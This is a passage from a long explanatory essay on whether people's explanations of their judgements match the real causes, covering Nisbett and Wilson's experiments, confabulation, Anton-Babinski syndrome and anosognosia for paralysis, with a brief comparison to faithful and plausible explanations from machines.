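# Do people's explanations of their own judgements match the real causes? Anton-Babinski syndrome, confabulation and the demand for explanations from machines

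## What it takes for an explanation to match the process behind a judgement

Most people can say why they took a job, disliked a stranger or bought one coat and not another. Psychologists, neurologists and philosophers have long asked whether such explanations describe what caused the judgement. Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage, such as patients with Anton-Babinski syndrome, who are blind and do not know it. Other evidence comes from experiments on healthy people. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded from such experiments, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements.

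The same question now applies to machines. People who want a computer program to explain its output tend to use human explanation as the model, so it matters how good human explanations are.

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that an outside observer cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that someone who discovers she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have found out the same way.

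### Four things a person can report

A person who talks about her own mind may be reporting any of the following:

- a sensation or an ability ("my knee hurts", "I can see the clock");
- the result of thinking, such as a belief, a preference or a decision;
- the process that led to that result, meaning what swayed her and by what steps;
- a justification, meaning a consideration that speaks for the result, whether or not it moved her.

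People easily confuse the result of a mental process with the process itself. They can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they found it, most can only answer that it just came to them. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could explain how he found it. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But the uncle's surname was itself a result, and he had no idea how he had found that.

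A justification can also be mistaken for a report of a cause. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is correct even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose the pair because of its position without knowing this, so he is wrong about the process when he gives brightness as the cause. Position swayed Swati too, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to pick that pair and wasn't trying to name a cause. Her justification is poor, since the pairs are identical, but it is not a failed report of a process. Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the best model of what real shoppers do, but the wording of their answers can't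 show this because all three shoppers use the same words.

Roberto knows which pair he chose, and his mistake about why he chose it is not evidence otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson themselves grant that people know some private facts with near certainty, such as what they are attending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separately assesses the evidence on how well people know their attitudes, their conscious experience and the causes of their attitudes. It notes that in many experiments showing that people are wrong about causes, the researchers accept what people say about their attitudes.

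Someone who is wrong about what caused their judgement can still be wrong about what they were thinking, too. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Carruthers about a shopper who says "I thought this pair was softest". If she made that up, she is wrong about the cause of her choice and wrong that she ever had the thought. Reports about causes and reports about thoughts therefore each need their own evidence.

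There is also a dispute about what counts as the process. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On that view, a shopper might not know that an item's position influenced her choice and still describe accurately how she decided. Some reports of conscious steps do hold up. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order, and then how they had worked it out. When people reported running through the letters in between, their response times rose with the length of the run they reported. When they said the answer had come automatically, they had answered fast, and the distance between the letters made no difference. This is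 good evidence about conscious steps, but it doesn't show whether people can report influences that never become conscious.

### Three sources for one sentence

In an example from Nisbett and Wilson, a guest says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people. She could have arrived at this explanation in at least three ways.

She may have direct access. While she was enjoying herself, some inner route showed her that the company was raising her mood.

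She may have inferred it from her own behaviour. She remembers that she stayed until two, talked the whole time and never went near the food, and she concludes what anyone watching her would conclude. The psychologist Daryl Bem came closest to holding that people generally know what they think and feel in this way. Someone might realise that she likes Thai food, for example, from noticing that she keeps driving across town for it.

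A person may also explain her judgement by applying a general theory of why people act. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a guest explaining why she enjoyed a party asks herself why people enjoy parties, finds the obvious answer, and quickly checks that her six worst enemies were not there. Such theories may come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), from a culture's unspoken assumptions, or from patterns a person has noticed in herself. If she has no theory ready, she may choose a cause that merely seems to go with the effect.

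All three routes may feel like looking inward, and all three may lead to the truth. Nisbett and Wilson accept that self-reports are sometimes right, but claim that this is because the general theory happened to fit the case. No one prominent defends the extreme view that people know their own minds only by watching what they do, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some uniquely first-person process must exist. The dispute is over which route produced a particular report.

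### Testing a reason against a known cause

Asking people again will not settle whether their explanations are right, so in most experiments in this field the experimenter controls one of the causes, asks people for their reasons, and compares the answers with what the experimenter already knows. The better designs add an observer control, a group of outsiders who guess at the causes without having been through the experience.

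A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson report in detail, has all of these parts. Women read a thick file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each factor had affected each rating. The true effect of the coffee spill was the difference in average ratings between readers whose file included it and readers whose file did not, and the effects of the other factors were calculated the same way. The observers saw no file and answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was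 attractive would affect their liking for her.

The results are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

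According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, readers denied that expecting to meet the applicant had affected their ratings of her flexibility, when it had a large effect, and they thought the spilled coffee had changed how sympathetic she seemed, when it had not.

Comparing people's answers with the known cause can show that they are wrong about what influenced them, but not why. They may have forgotten, felt embarrassed, or taken the question as Swati took it. Asking within seconds, as experimenters often did, makes forgetting less likely but leaves the other possibilities open. A correct answer is not strong evidence of self-knowledge by itself either. The readers scored 0.94 for intelligence, but observers who had never seen the file scored 0.98.

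Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. If speakers are more accurate than observers, a theory that both groups share cannot fully explain the speakers' accuracy. But the speakers may still have relied on private facts rather than any awareness of the process. For example, someone may know that she has always hated being slapped on the back by strangers, which an observer could not guess. An 18-year-old and a 40-year-old will also guess differently about how a very loud band affects a party. A fair comparison therefore needs observers who share the speaker's background and know a lot about her.

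Professional judgement needs an extra check. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to various indicators, but they may just be reciting what they were taught. Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking a broker for his weights before he sees the stocks, or asking him about the weights his colleague uses. If those answers predict his decisions as well as his report on himself does, the report adds no information.

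When observers explain a judgement as well as the speakers who made it, we don't need to assume that speakers have private access to its causes, but they may still have it. One person can read the time off a clock while another guesses it correctly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object along these lines that the similarity between the two groups is a confounded test. Each correlation above also covers only five factors and compares group averages, which can hide a reader who knew perfectly well what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data with other statistics found clear evidence of access. The study is strong evidence that people's theories shape what they report, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does.

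### Confabulation

German neurologists introduced the term "confabulation" in the early 1900s for the false memories of patients with what later doctors called Korsakoff's syndrome. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, defines the syndrome as a disorder, caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), that impairs memory and learning far more than other mental functions in an otherwise alert patient. Most patients have been drinking heavily for years. One of Kopelman's patients, a 61-year-old man he calls C, said he had been in hospital for two days when he had been there for about ten weeks. C also believed that his brother had moved abroad and that they had long been out of touch, though his brother was visiting every week.

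On the old definition, a confabulation was a false report about a memory. The philosopher Hirstein (2000), in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, still included falsity in his rough definition, but he later found fault with every part of the old one. A confabulation can be true, as when a Korsakoff patient says that today is Saturday and happens to be right, though his answer is no better founded than if he had said Tuesday. Nor does a confabulation have to be spoken. In one experiment, doctors anaesthetised the left half of patients' brains and asked them to point to the fabric they had felt. Some who had felt nothing pointed to a sample, although they could have pointed to a question mark. Confabulations don't have to be about memory either, since people who deny that they are blind or paralysed also invent explanations.

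Hirstein later defined confabulation by bad grounds rather than falsity. On this account, a person confabulates when she claims something and confidently believes it, but the thought is ill-grounded and she does not know that, though she should.

The last condition, "ought to know", fits C, whose mistake a healthy brain would have caught, better than it fits Roberto. Bortolotti argues in a blog post, *Confabulatory explanations*, that the true explanation can be unavailable in different senses: brain damage may put it beyond a patient's reach, whereas healthy people learn about position effects only by studying psychology. She calls their ignorance faultless. A definition that covers both cases has to leave out "ought to know". Confabulation is then a false or ungrounded account that someone gives sincerely, unaware that the grounds are missing.

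Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects grounds as the test, holding that a genuine memory can be ill-grounded and a confabulated one well-grounded. He uses causal history instead. In his view, a genuine memory depends on what the person's mind retained from the past, so that a different record would have led to a different memory, and a confabulation lacks that dependence.

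Confabulation differs from lying because the confabulator is sincere. Hirstein imagines a doctor who knows he has terminal cancer but tells an insurance agent that he has no pre-existing condition. That doctor is lying. A second doctor notices the same symptoms in himself but attributes each to a minor ailment, refuses to consider them together, and believes he is well. He is deceiving himself. C is not hiding anything or explaining away evidence, because he lacks the memories that would correct him. The line between confabulation and self-deception is not sharp, however, and to Hirstein, confabulation seems to be an extreme form of self-deception.

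Someone who guesses, by contrast, knows that he is guessing, and could say "I don't know" instead. Hirstein and his colleagues built a measure on that missing answer:

confabulation index = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + "don't know" answers)

Someone who gets four questions out of ten right, gives one wrong answer and says "I don't know" five times scores 1/6, or about 0.17. Someone who gets four right and six wrong scores 1. A reckless guesser would also score 1, so the index needs a separate check on whether people believe what they are saying.

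### Faithful and plausible explanations

Listeners often cannot tell that anything is wrong. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story was ordinary and he did not know the facts.

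An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, as MG's story was. It is faithful if it names the factors and steps that actually produced the output, such as a person's verdict or a program's score. Neither definition requires consciousness or sincerity, so both apply to machines. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and the letter gives low income as the reason. If the program would have approved the same application from a different postcode, and would have refused this one at any income, the letter's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A tester can find out by again controlling the cause, this time by changing the postcode and rerunning the program. This is harder with people because someone who rates the same job applicant twice remembers the first time, which is one reason to compare groups of readers.

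Plausible explanations are often also faithful. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. Nisbett and Wilson expect plausible explanations to be unfaithful when the real cause is hard to notice or seems too trivial to matter, such as the order in which someone saw a row of nightgowns. In those cases, a listener who relies on the same everyday theories as the speaker will find the wrong explanation more convincing than the right one.

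An explanation can also be partly faithful, if it names the right factor but gets the steps wrong. Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that they come after the judgement, but they can still be true. For example, the man's account of why he dislikes the stranger who hit him is post hoc and true.

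## Anton-Babinski syndrome: blind patients who say they can see

Patients with Anton-Babinski syndrome are completely blind but say they can see. Most have had a stroke that damaged both sides of the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Neurologists call unawareness of one's own impairment anosognosia. A doctor can check the patient's claim without relying on their word, because blindness affects reflexes and eye movements, and patients bump into furniture.

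### How the syndrome got its name

In Letter 50 of his *Moral Letters to Lucilius*, the Roman philosopher Seneca described Harpaste, a clown in his household who had suddenly gone blind. "She does not know that she is blind," he wrote. She kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms because, she said, her own were too dark. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, call this the first description of the syndrome. Seneca insisted that the story was true, but he told it to make a moral point about people who blame Rome or their youth for their own greed and bad temper. Berno (2020), in *Blinded by the Vice*, reads even the name as meaningful, since a closely related word meant both a ball game and an eyewash. Many later patients made similar complaints about dark rooms, but Seneca gave no medical details that would allow a diagnosis.

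The neurologist Constantin von Monakow published two cases in 1885. One patient was a blind man of 70 who did not know that he was blind and often thought he was in a dark hall. An autopsy showed damage on both sides of his brain. McGlynn and Schacter (1989) reviewed both cases, and those of the following century, in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*.

The syndrome is named after Gabriel Anton, an Austrian neuropsychiatrist. In 1896 he reported on Ursula M., a 56-year-old woman who was completely blind and unaware of it. In an 1899 paper he discussed her again, along with two other patients, Johann F. and Juliane H. According to *Gabriel Anton (1858–1933)* (Grzybowski and Żołnierz, 2021), those two were deaf from damage to both temporal lobes and did not know it either. Ursula M.'s autopsy showed damage on both sides to areas that further process visual information,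 and damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Anton thought her unawareness came from the loss of fibres linking the visual areas to the rest of the cortex.

The word "anosognosia" came later, from work on a different disorder. On 11 June 1914, the neurologist Joseph Babinski told the Neurological Society of Paris about two patients who were paralysed on the left side and seemed not to know it. He proposed the word for this apparent unawareness. According to Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, Babinski asked whether the unawareness was real or feigned but did not settle on an answer.

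In 1918, Anton's colleague Albrecht proposed naming the blindness syndrome after him. Doctors now use "Anton syndrome", "Anton-Babinski syndrome" and "visual anosognosia" for the same condition. LITFL's *Anton syndrome*, a page on a medical education website, notes that some writers use "Anton-Babinski syndrome" for every kind of anosognosia. The double name lends itself to this broader use because Babinski contributed the general concept, and his own two cases involved paralysis.

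The word "denial" causes more confusion than the name "Anton-Babinski syndrome". McGlynn and Schacter found that some doctors used it neutrally, for any patient who says that nothing is wrong, while others used it to mean a psychological defence in someone who half knows the truth. A medical note that a patient "denies visual loss" may therefore record only what she said.

### Signs, causes and course

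Light still narrows these patients' pupils, because that reflex runs from the eye through the brainstem and doesn't need the visual cortex. But they don't blink when a hand moves suddenly towards their eyes. EyeWiki's *Anton Syndrome*, an ophthalmologists' reference page, says they can move their eyes in a direction the doctor names but cannot follow a finger or a light. If the doctor announces a handshake, the patient may hold out a hand in the wrong direction. These signs show that the patient cannot see and that the fault is in the brain.

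*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but maintained that she could see. When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. Yet her behaviour had partly adapted to her blindness. At meals she felt for the cutlery on her tray, and she accepted help with eating while still denying that anything was wrong with her sight.

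A recent case shows how doctors now diagnose the syndrome. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. He could not identify objects by sight but recognised them by touch, and he did not blink at threats, although his pupils reacted normally. A scan showed fresh bleeding about 6.5 centimetres across at the back of the right half of his brain and old damage at the back of the left half. He had lived independently until then, so the new bleeding had probably completed a loss of sight that the old damage had begun, though nobody had formally tested his sight before.

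The man deteriorated the next day, and surgeons removed part of the clot. On the fifth day he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He also said he could see. When doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he said he saw a white coat. Another time he misnamed a watch and, when they corrected him, insisted he had named it correctly.

A scan cannot confirm the syndrome, because it shows damage and not whether the patient believes he can see. Doctors diagnose it by comparing what a patient can see with what he says he can see. They also need to know whether he is generally confused, so it mattered that this man knew where he was. Ferreira and colleagues still had no structured delirium screening to consult, and could not rule out delirium or the effects of medication. The case is therefore better evidence that he was wrong about his sight than that his mind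 was otherwise clear.

The unawareness itself has no established treatment. Doctors treat the cause and help the patient learn to cope with poor sight, which is harder when he thinks he doesn't need to. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Atallah, Badary and Almealawy of 72 cases, in which 45.8% of patients improved to some degree, but that figure combines many kinds of improvement. Their own patient acknowledged before he left hospital that his vision was poor. After 28 months he still had tunnel vision, though he had regained much of his independence at home.

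Most cases begin suddenly. Patients usually become aware of their blindness over days or weeks, but it can take far longer. McGlynn and Schacter mention a woman who denied her blindness for a year and then exclaimed, "My God, I am blind!" Doctors agree that the syndrome is rare, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is. Nearly everything written about it is based on single patients or small groups.

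### What patients claim to see

*Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak, 1995) reports on a stroke patient who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. When an examiner held up a comb, she described a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the image might be coming from her memory rather than from a real exercise book. She replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

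She could still picture things, because she could answer questions about the shapes of letters and the colours of familiar objects. Goldenberg and colleagues could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had just heard or touched. They quote an older description of the same process, in which a patient hears someone strike a match, or feels its warmth, and believes he sees it. Their patient may really have had an image of an exercise book in mind, but she didn't know where it came from.

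The neurologist D. N. Levine described a man who, unlike the woman with the comb, did not confabulate a scene. When his doctor held up some fingers, he said that he couldn't attempt to tell how many there were. The doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, and he raised his voice and said, "I can see well!!!" He knew that he could not answer the question, but he still believed that he could see well.

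Other patients make excuses when they fail to see something. In 1920 Bychowski reported on a 30-year-old soldier who had been left completely blind by a bullet through the back of the head. The man said he read the newspapers, and when anyone asked what was in them, he always answered, "As always, about the war." If asked to read aloud, he said that he had a headache, that the room was too dark or that he needed a good pair of glasses. When he walked into things, he blamed the darkness. Under pressure he sometimes admitted quietly that his vision was poor, but at the next question he went back to his excuses. Any general explanation of the syndrome has to cover this soldier as well as the woman who saw an exercise book and the man who described nothing.

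### Explanations of the unawareness

A more specific version of Anton's disconnection idea survives, in which the visual areas no longer send information to the brain's speech areas, but the speech areas produce an answer anyway. Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues (2007) provide some support in *Anton's Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection*. Their patient had the syndrome after damage to only the left visual area and the corpus callosum, and they conclude that cutting the connections between the visual areas may be enough to cause it. Michel and colleagues object that if only the speech areas lacked visual information, the patient should be able to show in other ways that he is blind. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because Maddula's patient behaved partly like a blind woman when she felt for her cutlery. Her walking into things is harder to explain on this account.

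Another theory, which Weinstein and Kahn championed in the 1950s, is that patients are defending themselves against a terrible fact. Michel and colleagues reject it because people who have lost half their visual field, or who have an eye disease, usually accept the loss once someone proves it to them. Their argument is weaker for patients with total blindness, who often resist proof. A case that Hemphill and Klein published in 1948 is more direct evidence against the theory. Their patient had been blind for 14 years and had always known it. Then an illness impaired her memory and left her confused, and she began to insist that she could see and to describe people she believed were in front of her. Her blindness was no longer a new shock, so it is hard to explain why she would suddenly need a defence against it. A wish to be well may still contribute in other patients, but McGlynn and Schacter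 pointed out that no one had properly studied whether it does.

Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that their patient mistook mental images for sight. This fits her well, as it does a blind man whom Swartz and Brust described in 1984. He hallucinated during alcohol withdrawal and believed that his vision had come back. The hallucinations and the belief both disappeared within six days. But images alone cannot be the cause, because people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have elaborate visual hallucinations after losing their sight and still know that they are blind or nearly blind. A patient must also fail at reality monitoring, the ability to tell images produced by the mind from those that come through the eyes. Even then, the theory doesn't explain Levine's patient, who gave no sign of seeing anything in particular.

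Inattention to what is missing may explain why some patients don't notice their blindness, but probably not all. People with neglect, a disorder of attention that often follows damage to the right side of the brain, fail to notice things on one side. Neglect and unawareness of visual loss often occur together, but researchers have found people with either one and not the other. Neglect of one side would also not explain why some people fail to notice that they have lost all colour vision or have a blind area in the centre of their sight.

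Memory loss is a better-supported explanation. In 1907 Redlich and Bonvicini described a 21-year-old man with a brain tumour. They could gradually get him to admit that he was blind, but he forgot at once and said he was completely healthy. Redlich and Dorsey, who reported six cases in 1945, thought their patients' disorientation, poor memory and confabulation closely resembled Korsakoff's syndrome. But Bychowski's soldier had no noticeable problem with memory, attention or intellect. Michel and colleagues add that most patients slowly learn that they are blind and don't go back to believing that they can see, which would be surprising if they couldn't form lasting memories. The older cases are less consistent. The soldier went back and forth between admitting and denying his blindness, and so did a patient of Bergman's, who admitted it when he was oriented and denied it when he was most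 confused.

These theories are hard to choose between because few of the doctors measured what the theories describe. McGlynn and Schacter complain that case reports rarely define unawareness or test for it objectively, and that no one had systematically studied how it relates to patients' other mental problems. The evidence shows that no single theory fits every patient, but it often doesn't show which theory fits a particular patient.

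### How people notice that their sight has changed

Levine proposed that people notice a sensation immediately but have to infer that one is missing. For example, everyone has a blind spot in each eye where the optic nerve leaves it, but nobody sees a hole there.

Michel and colleagues develop this idea into a general account of how people notice visual loss. It depends on metacognition, which means monitoring one's own mental states and abilities and forming beliefs about them. They describe a sequence of steps:

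1. The brain uses memories of past seeing to form an expectation of what normal vision would deliver.
2. It compares this expectation with the signals now arriving from the eyes.
3. If the two differ, the mismatch produces an error signal.
4. The error signal reaches the brain's metacognitive systems, and the person revises her belief about her own sight.

Suppose a woman wakes up and her bedroom curtains look blurred. She remembers that their pattern was sharp yesterday, notices the difference and concludes that something is wrong with her eyes. If any of these steps fails, she will go on believing that her vision is fine. Michel and colleagues summarise this as "no news is good news".

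The process can fail because mental images replace the missing signals. If a patient expects to see objects and has images of objects, the comparison shows no mismatch. The woman with the comb is the clearest example.

It can also fail because the patient has no usable expectation. People seem to use some of the same brain areas to see and to picture what seeing was like, so one stroke may remove both abilities. Michel and colleagues use this to explain why some people lose colour vision without noticing. One such man said that everything the doctors showed him was greyish, and when they confronted him about this, he blamed poor lighting. When they asked whether he had found it hard to eat colourless food, he said he hadn't, because one knows what colour food is, and spinach is "just green". He still knew facts about colour, but they had not alerted him to the loss. Levine's patient may have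 had a similar problem with vision as a whole.

In slow eye diseases, patients' expectations of their sight may change. Someone whose sight fades over ten years may compare today's vision with last month's and find them much the same.

Finally, an error signal may arise but fail to change the person's belief. This could happen when damage affects the front of the brain, which is important for metacognition. Some of the rare patients whose blindness comes from damage outside the visual cortex also have frontal damage. Even before a stroke, people may differ in how readily such signals change their beliefs. Among patients who have lost half their visual field, those who are unaware of the loss tend to be overconfident when solving riddles.

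Oddly, this account predicts that people should notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one. A patient with no working visual cortex may be unable either to see or to form an expectation of seeing. As some of the cortex recovers, she can form expectations again, and the dim or patchy vision she has regained falls short of them. The man who blamed the lighting became aware of his loss as his colour vision slowly returned over two months. Ferreira's patient admitted that his sight was poor at about the time he could first identify objects close to his face.

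Maddula's patient seems to have only partly recognised that she was blind. Towards the end of her hospital stay she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room was dark, and her doctors took this as a sign that she had regained some perception of light. She had noticed that something was wrong but, like Harpaste, blamed the room. Michel and colleagues list as an open question why some patients blame their surroundings while others deny that they have failed at all.

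The timing of recovery is weak evidence by itself, because a patient whose vision improves after a stroke is often becoming more alert as well. A case from 1946 avoids this problem because it compares two halves of one person's vision. Stengel and Steele's patient had tumours in the frontal lobes and had lost his sight through pressure on the optic nerves. On the right, where he was totally blind, he denied any problem even when they demonstrated it. On the left, where he had some sight, he occasionally admitted that it was impaired. General confusion should have affected both sides equally. The case fits the prediction better than the mechanism behind it, because the damage had apparently spared his visual cortex and he should still have been able to form expectations.

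The account includes so many possible points of failure that it can be made to fit almost any patient after the fact. Researchers could test it more easily by repeatedly measuring vision, mental imagery and awareness in the same patients as they recover.

### Two studies of brain damage

Two studies published in 2023 looked for patterns across many patients. Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, analysed 267 locations of brain damage that had caused vision loss or weakness, some in people who were aware of their problem and some in people who were not. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions are normally active in step with each location, then looked for the connections associated with unawareness.

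Unawareness of vision loss was associated with connections to the posterior cingulate and to the visual association cortex, which processes visual signals after the primary visual cortex. Unawareness of weakness was associated with connections to different regions. Both kinds of unawareness were also associated with connections to the precuneus and to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. Memory therefore seems to matter for noticing a loss, as Michel and colleagues propose, but a connection to the hippocampus does not show that any particular patient had a memory problem.

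*Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, a conference abstract by Monai, Palacino and colleagues, describes a Padua study that compared Anton-Babinski syndrome with anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients don't know that they are paralysed on one side. The researchers took 16 published cases of Anton-Babinski syndrome and drew each patient's damage onto a standard brain. For comparison, they chose 16 people who were blind in half the visual field and copied each person's damage onto the other side of the brain, creating 16 artificial cases of damage on both sides. They also included 28 patients who were unaware of their paralysis and 35 who were aware of it.

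The damage in Anton-Babinski syndrome covered the primary visual cortex and the visual areas around it. In the comparison group, it was concentrated in the primary visual cortex, the white matter beneath it or both. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023) report in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* that both kinds of unawareness also involved disconnection of regions in the upper frontal and parietal lobes. These regions help control attention and combine information from different senses.

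Both studies suggest that unawareness of blindness depends on visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex. This fits the idea that the damage can remove a patient's visual expectations along with her sight. The studies differ on what unawareness of blindness shares with unawareness of paralysis. Kletenik and colleagues emphasise memory, while the Padua group emphasises attention.

Both groups predicted these disconnections from healthy brains rather than measuring them in the patients, and a brain that has had several strokes may not work the same way. The Padua comparison also relied on artificial damage that no one actually had, so the researchers could not check their assumption that a person with such damage would know he was blind.

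### Losing half the visual field without noticing

Few people are totally blind without knowing it, but many fail to notice a smaller loss of sight. Damage to the visual cortex on one side causes hemianopia, blindness in half the visual field. Patients who are unaware of it seldom confabulate, and they often accept that they have a problem once a doctor maps their visual field and shows them the result.

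Michel and colleagues list six estimates of how many people with hemianopia are unaware of it: 19%, 41%, 55%, 62%, 85% and 88%. They suggest that timing explains part of the spread. The 62% estimate comes from patients tested within 24 hours, and the 19% estimate from patients tested within a week of a stroke. With more time, some patients may well have noticed the problem, perhaps by bumping into things. But the two studies tested different people, so they don't show that awareness rises this quickly.

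The estimates also depend on what researchers count as unawareness. Bisiach and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3. Patients scored 0 if they mentioned the problem in reply to a general question about their difficulties, and 3 if they did not acknowledge it even after a demonstration. Counting everyone above 0 gives a much higher figure than counting only those who scored 3. In 1949 Critchley found that only a quarter of patients with hemianopia were totally unaware of it, though others were partly unaware. A single average of such different measurements would mean little. Michel and colleagues conclude that more than half of patients are unaware at first, which is plausible but depends heavily on the studies that found the higher rates.

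People with eye diseases can miss a large loss of vision even without brain damage. In a study of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina, 56% were unaware of the blind areas they had with both eyes open. Some of these areas were about as large as a hand at arm's length. Other studies of the disease found that 84% and 98% were unaware. Michel and colleagues also point out that only half of people with the most common form of glaucoma know they have it. This is weaker evidence, because people can notice their sight getting worse without knowing they have glaucoma, and those in the early stages may have little loss to notice.

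### Abilities and reasons

These cases show that a drastic change in one's own sight can go unnoticed. They don't show that the patients are wrong about everything in their minds. The woman with the comb may have described her mental image accurately and been wrong only in thinking that it came through her eyes. No one can say whether Levine's patient was having any visual experience.

The syndrome also concerns an ability, whereas people who explain a choice or a judgement are giving their reasons for it. The patients' excuses are the closest they come to this. Bychowski's soldier sincerely but wrongly said he could not read because the room was dark. He believed he could see, so he needed some other explanation for being unable to read. A healthy person who explains why she liked a job applicant is not relying on a false belief of that kind. Only direct study of people's reasons can establish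 whether her explanation is also wrong, and how often such explanations are.

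## Anosognosia for hemiplegia: paralysed patients who say they can move

Most reported patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia, including Babinski's two, are paralysed on the left side of the body, usually after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Unlike a blind patient, a paralysed patient can usually see the evidence against what she says by looking at her arm.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a report on one such patient, CR. She never mentioned the paralysis of her left side unless someone asked. When her examiners asked about her left arm, she always said it could move without any problem. When they asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with her performance.

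CR apparently saw nothing to excuse, but other patients make excuses when asked to move. Kennepohl, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, quotes a patient who was asked to clap and replied, "I am not in the theatre". Another, when his doctor asked him to lift an arm, said, "I'm not Superman!"

A patient can also admit the paralysis and still misjudge its consequences. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, describe an 89-year-old woman six months after her stroke. Once doctors had shown her that her left arm was paralysed, she rated the strength of its elbow and hand at zero out of ten. Yet she insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if they would let her, although she could not leave her wheelchair.

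### How common it is

Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested patients at two Swiss hospitals who had a weak or paralysed left arm after a stroke in the right half of the brain. The researchers counted patients as unaware if they acknowledged the problem only after a demonstration, or still did not acknowledge it afterwards.

| Time since the stroke | Patients tested | Unaware |
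|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 18% |
| About 6 months | 19 | 5% (one patient) |

Most patients evidently recover their awareness quickly, so a study that starts a week late will miss many cases. The exact fall in cases is less certain, because only 14 patients took part in all three rounds of tests.

The figures also depend on how anosognosia is defined. Another 18% of the patients at three days mentioned their weakness only when someone asked specifically about their limbs. Including them would raise the first figure to 50%, but there is good reason to leave them out. Baier and Karnath looked at 17 such patients and found that 16 had simply mentioned another symptom first, and acknowledged the weakness as soon as they were asked about it.

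Even studies with similar definitions report different rates. Aimola Davies and colleagues compare the 9% that Baier and Karnath found among 128 patients with the 45% found among 55 patients in a 1981 study. The 1981 study included only patients with strokes in the right half of the brain, while Baier and Karnath included strokes on either side. Unawareness seems to be less common after damage to the left half, although many of those patients have language problems that make them hard to interview.

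### Predicting a movement and checking it

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review theories based on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman decides to lift a cup. Her brain prepares commands for the muscles and uses a copy of those commands to predict how the movement will feel and look. A mechanism called a comparator then checks the prediction against signals from her joints, skin and eyes. If they match, she experiences herself lifting the cup. If they differ enough, the comparator produces an error signal and she notices that something has gone wrong.

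On this account, the experience of moving comes mainly from the prediction. Feedback matters when it contradicts the prediction, but healthy people overlook small differences between the movement they planned and the one they made. If a stroke paralyses the woman's arm but she can still intend to move it, her brain still predicts the movement. If no error signal follows, she experiences the prediction as a movement.

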